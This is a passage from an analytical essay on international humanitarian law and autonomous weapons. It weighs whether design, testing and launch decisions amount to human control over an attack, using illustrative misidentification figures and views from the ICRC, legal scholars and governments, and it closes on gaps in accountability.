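Until there is such an instrument, the life-cycle wording is not itself binding. Article 36 requires parties to Additional Protocol I to review new weapons, with or without the report. Governments can cite the recommendations on testing and training to each other as a benchmark, and delegations can reopen every line of them before 2028. Guiding principle (b) and its recommendation on responsibility across the life cycle also remain in place. If the next instrument were a protocol containing the clause on legal review, the US and Türkiye would be bound by treaty to conduct such reviews only if they chose to join it.

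## Whether control before an attack counts as control over it

Türkiye joined the September 2026 consensus on the understanding that nobody has to control a weapon directly at every phase of its use. Many governments share the idea behind this, which is that people can control an attack through decisions they made before it. They seldom set out the reasoning in full, but it runs roughly like this:

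1. IHL requires people to make judgements about attacks.
2. Decisions about design, testing, training and orders help to fix what an attack does.
3. People who make those decisions are therefore exercising control over the attack.
4. Enough control of this kind can satisfy the need for a human role.

The phrase "control across the life cycle" can also express three claims of different strength. The first is that earlier control is *useful* because it makes unlawful strikes less likely. The second is that it is *necessary*, so nobody can properly control an attack without it. The third is that it is *sufficient*, so people who have done enough of it don't need to do anything more. Governments that disagree about the third claim can support the same wording because it doesn't specify which claim they are making.

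### Whose judgement the law requires

The best defence of the premise about human judgement is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025. States and armed groups are abstractions, so they can apply the law only through people, and the treaty rule on precautions expressly addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can do technical tasks, such as matching a signal to a library, but people have to determine whether an object is a military objective and whether the software is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

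Some of these judgements depend on facts that a sensor can't detect. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he is doing it to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him during the theft as a participant in the fighting. They may not attack him on that basis if he wants to sell the weapons for personal gain, even though his movements could look identical in both cases.

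Israel made the sharpest objection in its submission to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a collection of governments' and organisations' views. It argued that international law does not require human control over weapons, and that control, predictability and reliability may help a state to follow the rules but are not rules. In the same collection, the US repeated its objection to "control" and added that no single level of human judgement suits every situation.

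These are good objections to treating "human control" as an existing legal standard. They are weaker against a premise about judgement, and Israel itself wanted lawyers to consider the type and level of human input when assessing a weapon's legality.

The Canadian legal scholar West (2024) raised a more practical challenge in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, suggesting that programmers could build many legal judgements into a weapon beforehand. They could program it to treat doubtful cases as civilian, to engage only people doing something obviously hostile, such as planting a bomb, or never to engage children. West still held the commander responsible for the result. On her account, a person has to judge that the attack is lawful but doesn't have to judge each target.

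### What testing fixes, and what it leaves open

Decisions made in advance affect what a weapon does. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which drew on a meeting with independent experts and on experience with civilian robots, distinguishes reliability from predictability. Reliability is how often a system fails, while predictability is how well people can foresee its performance in a particular situation. People can make the consequences of using a weapon more predictable by limiting its task, surroundings, running time and area of operation.

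The main objection, from the same paper, is that every autonomous system is unpredictable to some degree because its surroundings trigger what it does, and the people who designed and tested it don't control those surroundings.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a munition carries enough small warheads to attack every vehicle it identifies as military. In tests, it detects 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. A commander sends it into an area with ten military vehicles, and it examines every vehicle once.

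| Civilian vehicles in the area | Correct strikes expected | Wrong strikes expected | Share of strikes that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 | about 1% |
| 40 | 9 | 0.4 | about 4% |
| 400 | 9 | 4 | about 31% |

The weapon and its test record are the same in every row. In the last row, 1% of 400 civilian vehicles is four, so four of the thirteen expected strikes are wrong. With 900 civilian vehicles, half of the expected strikes would be wrong. Testers who used equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles would correctly report that about one strike in a hundred was wrong, but that figure would badly mislead a commander looking at a road crowded with civilian vehicles.

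If the errors are independent, an expected 0.4 wrong strikes among 40 civilian vehicles still means about a one in three chance of hitting at least one, and among 400 vehicles the chance rises to 98%. But the errors may well not be independent. If the software confuses one model of lorry with a troop carrier, a whole convoy of those lorries is in danger.

IHL sets no acceptable percentage. In the ICRC's view, a commander makes an indiscriminate attack by activating an autonomous weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. That would rule out the case with 400 civilian vehicles and perhaps the one with 40. West argued that autonomous weapons can be lawful, depending on where they are used. A maritime drone that cannot tell warships from civilian ships could be lawful in a naval battle where only warships are present. She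 contrasted this with an example from the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, a road that carries both military and civilian traffic.

Engineers can make wrong strikes much less likely. Suppose they follow West's suggestion and make the software more cautious, so that it detects only 60% of military vehicles but mistakes just 0.1% of civilian ones for military ones. Among 400 civilian vehicles, the expected result is then six correct strikes and 0.4 wrong ones, or about 6% wrong. A cap on engagements reduces the total harm, but each strike is as likely to be a mistake as before. If the commander limits the original munition to three strikes on the crowded road, about one of them will still be wrong.

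West wrote that before relying on a system, a commander needs to know how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system can tell them apart, and how current its data are. Testers can measure how well the system tells them apart, but more testing would only make the 1% figure more certain. Someone still has to find out how many civilian vehicles are on the road.

West and the ICRC also disagree about what kind of prediction is good enough. For West, testing, programming constraints and limits on use may make a weapon based on machine learning predictable enough for a responsible commander. The ICRC wants reviewers and users to be able to understand and explain the weapon's output as well as predict it. If the weapon's workings are too opaque for that, the ICRC regards it as indiscriminate by nature. On that view, the munition could be unlawful everywhere even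 if the 90% and 1% figures were accurate.

### When shaping an attack becomes controlling it

In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK defended treating influence over a weapon as control, saying that people should exercise judgement at numerous points in the life cycle to "influence, direct or limit" a system's behaviour and effects. This argument has some force, because an engineer who makes a munition less ready to attack may save more civilians than an operator who watches it fly. Campaigners also count early decisions as part of control. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), by the group that coordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Australia, lists decision-making, technological and operational components that are together necessary for control.

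But "influence" is a weaker standard than control. An engineer who limits a lorry's top speed affects every journey it makes without deciding where it goes. The research institute SIPRI (2020), in a joint project with the ICRC, asked how people can keep their necessary role in decisions to use force "in specific attacks". Engineers usually know nothing about any specific attack, so it is more accurate to say that engineers and testers control the weapon, and that their work gives a commander the means to control an attack.

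The answer also depends on when an attack begins, which lawyers dispute. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, even if the strike comes much later. People have to make the legal assessment, and they must do so by activation because the weapon then selects targets without them. The ICRC found support in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

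If an attack begins at launch, a commander who launches a radar-hunting drone is deciding on an attack, and that decision counts as control over it. Design, testing and purchase still come before the attack. The disagreement about the life cycle is therefore narrower than the slogans make it sound, since hardly anyone denies that the launch decision matters.

On the ICRC's reading, however, the commander must be satisfied at launch that *every* strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. West's simpler test is whether the target was lawful when someone launched the strike, given the information available at the time. This works well for a rifle, but a commander who launches an autonomous drone may not yet have a particular target. West's test then becomes similar to the ICRC's, because the commander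 can only assess the range of targets that the drone might select.

Proportionality can be easier to judge in advance when several strikes form a single attack. The ICRC accepts that when a commander sends loitering weapons against radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system, the value of each strike may depend on its contribution to the whole attack. A drone on an open-ended patrol has no such plan, so someone has to weigh each strike separately.

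### An update that the operator cannot see

A second illustrative case shows how control at the moment of use can fail without earlier checks. Critics of life-cycle language often worry that it weakens this control.

Suppose an operator now has to approve every strike by the same munition, but sees only the software's label for each target and not the vehicle itself. Engineers then retrain the software with new images of military lorries, and it starts to mistake 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones, up from 1%. With ten military and 40 civilian vehicles in the area, the operator would approve, on average, nine correct strikes and two wrong ones, so about 18% of the approved strikes would be wrong. The labels look the same as before the update, so they give the operator no reason to refuse.

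In its submission to the United Nations, Palestine called this kind of approval a "nominal human input", which it defined as one that brings no wider information to the decision, so that the result is the same as if nobody had intervened. In 2019 the ICRC said a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. It called supervision with the ability to deactivate a weapon an absolute minimum but "no panacea", partly because people tend to trust the machine.

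The operator depends on engineers and testers who act before the attack. A camera would help the operator, but engineers would have to fit it during design. Testers could find the fault by running the new software on 400 civilian vehicles and getting about 20 errors instead of four.

Governments on both sides of the treaty debate accept that earlier control is necessary. Austria, which wants a treaty, told the United Nations that states must constantly reassess changes to a weapon, including changes to its data, during research, development, acquisition and use. The UK, which prefers non-binding norms, wanted the life-cycle approach to cover any change to a system or its operating environment. The ICRC considers a new legal review obligatory if machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. The need for earlier control is therefore well supported, at least for weapons whose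 software can change.

### When earlier decisions are enough

Sanders made the clearest case that earlier controls can be enough, arguing that with sufficient controls in place, a weapon could lawfully strike without human intervention after deployment. Those controls include the decision to deploy. Neither she nor any of the governments discussed here makes the much stronger claim that good design and testing make even that decision unnecessary. The disagreement is about whether people have to do anything after a properly informed commander has launched the weapon.

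| Who | Is control before the launch decision necessary? | Can people have done enough by launch? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders, on Australia's model | Yes, including standards for each stage | Yes, with suitable design and limits on deployment |
| United Kingdom | Yes, at numerous points | Depends on the weapon and the context |
| United States | Recommends practical steps at different stages | Sometimes, if they allow appropriate human judgement |
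| Israel | Recognises no separate legal requirement of control | Depends on existing IHL and the operational context |
| ICRC | Yes | Only under strict limits |
| Austria and Stop Killer Robots | Yes | Only if the user understands the weapon and its surroundings and can limit its use |
| Ireland | Yes | No: people must be able to intervene and deactivate it |

Nearly all the states and groups in this debate accept that control before an attack is useful. More surprisingly, Ireland asked for more control after launch than Stop Killer Robots did. In its submission to the United Nations, the coalition wanted a user who can make a moral and legal judgement about an attack's effects and restrict the weapon in time and space, all of which a person could do before launch. Ireland also wanted people to be able to interrupt a weapon throughout its life cycle, including after launch.

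The argument that control before an attack is enough is strongest where there are no civilians. West gave the sea, the air, the desert and the Arctic as examples of places where an attack may carry little or no risk of harming them. These places correspond to the row with no civilian vehicles in the table of vehicles. The commander can still waste ammunition or miss a target, but there is nothing civilian for the software to mistake for a military vehicle.

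Under some conditions, even the ICRC would accept a weapon that nobody can recall. Its proposed treaty rules call for supervision and the ability to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. It would also have to be predictable, operate where there are no civilians, and stay within limits on time, area and number of strikes. Its targets could only be objects that are military by nature, a restriction the ICRC (2026) proposed again in August. Under these conditions, limits set in advance would be enough. The ICRC and those who argue that control before an attack is sufficient therefore disagree mainly about how far that argument extends beyond such cases.

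The strongest objection to counting earlier control comes from the duty to do everything feasible to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC concluded that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. A self-deactivation mechanism does not fulfil the duty by itself either. A commander also cannot excuse a failure to call off a strike by pointing out that the drone has no abort link. If another available weapon would let someone stop the strike in time, the law may require the commander to use it.

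This prevents a ministry from leaving out the radio link to save money and then arguing that intervention was not feasible. West's position here is closer to the ICRC's than her general defence of autonomous weapons suggests. She thought the law forbids commanders from using an AI system that assesses targets or civilian harm less well than the people available to do it. For systems that keep learning, she also favoured the legal scholar Peter Margulies's approach, which requires a unit to monitor the weapon continuously and be able to shut it down.

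Governments can still disagree about what is "feasible", which means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. If an enemy is jamming radio links, one government may conclude that staying in contact with the drone was impossible, while another may conclude that the operators should not have launched it over a town.

### Who answers when many people decide

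Moyes feared in 2019 that spreading responsibility across a weapon's life cycle would leave no one responsible. That March, the ICRC also warned of a "diffusion of moral responsibility" in decisions to use force. Sanders identified an everyday version of the problem, in which each official assumes legal compliance is someone else's job.

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explained in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that investigators may struggle to establish when and where an official broke a particular obligation, or how different people's breaches are connected, because so many people are involved. It is also unclear when a developer's or buyer's conduct amounts to taking part in a war crime.

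West replied that many people are involved in every weapon, and that the law already deals with this through command responsibility. Commanders answer for their own decisions, and for subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. West would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised a use consistent with its purpose and with IHL, and acted properly if something went wrong. The UK similarly told the United Nations that trained operators and commanders at every level are accountable once a weapon is deployed.

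This reply works well for the crowded road. A commander who has read the test report and knows there are about 400 civilian vehicles in the area should expect about four wrong strikes. The testers' report is then evidence of what the commander knew. Bo and colleagues write that anyone who uses such a weapon knowing it will cause excessive civilian harm could face criminal liability. Records from earlier in the life cycle make such knowledge easier to prove, so involving more people can strengthen accountability.

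It works much less well for the unnoticed update. Suppose the engineers added the new images in good faith, the testing office forgot to repeat its tests, and the commander had no reason to suspect that either had happened. The commander's responsibility for subordinates doesn't apply, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a munition is not a subordinate. West would hold the testing office accountable for any negligence. But according to Bo and colleagues, lawyers still dispute whether even recklessness about an attack's effects is enough for a war crime, and failure to take precautions is not itself an international crime. West conceded that when software fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, no individual is criminally liable.

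West relied on the state to fill the gap. The acts of armed forces count legally as acts of their state, so a state that deploys an unpredictable weapon should accept responsibility for unlawful attacks, stop using the weapon and pay full reparation. This principle is fair, but it applies only if the state has breached its legal obligations, and Bo and colleagues found that it can be hard to establish whether unintended harm is a breach. The US view in 2020 was that accidental harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation. Under that view, victims might often get nothing, so West's conclusion that there is no accountability gap is too strong.

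Other critics question whether command responsibility can serve this purpose at all. Sharma (2026) objected that the traditional doctrine assumes meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots likewise argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the March session in Geneva, that accountability requires such control, a key part of which is the user's understanding of how a weapon functions. This is the most serious weakness in the reply. A military can always name a commander who will answer for a weapon, but naming one doesn't show that the commander could foresee or limit what the weapon did.

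Ireland asked for a clear line of responsibility from the human reasons for deploying a weapon to the consequences of its use. Bo and colleagues recommended that states work out who should do what, when and where, and what knowledge and care the law expects of each person. A ministry could require engineers to report every change to the munition's recognition software, forbid commanders to launch it until a named test officer has approved the new version, and make commanders record what they knew about civilian traffic. After a wrong strike, investigators could check who had failed to do their part.
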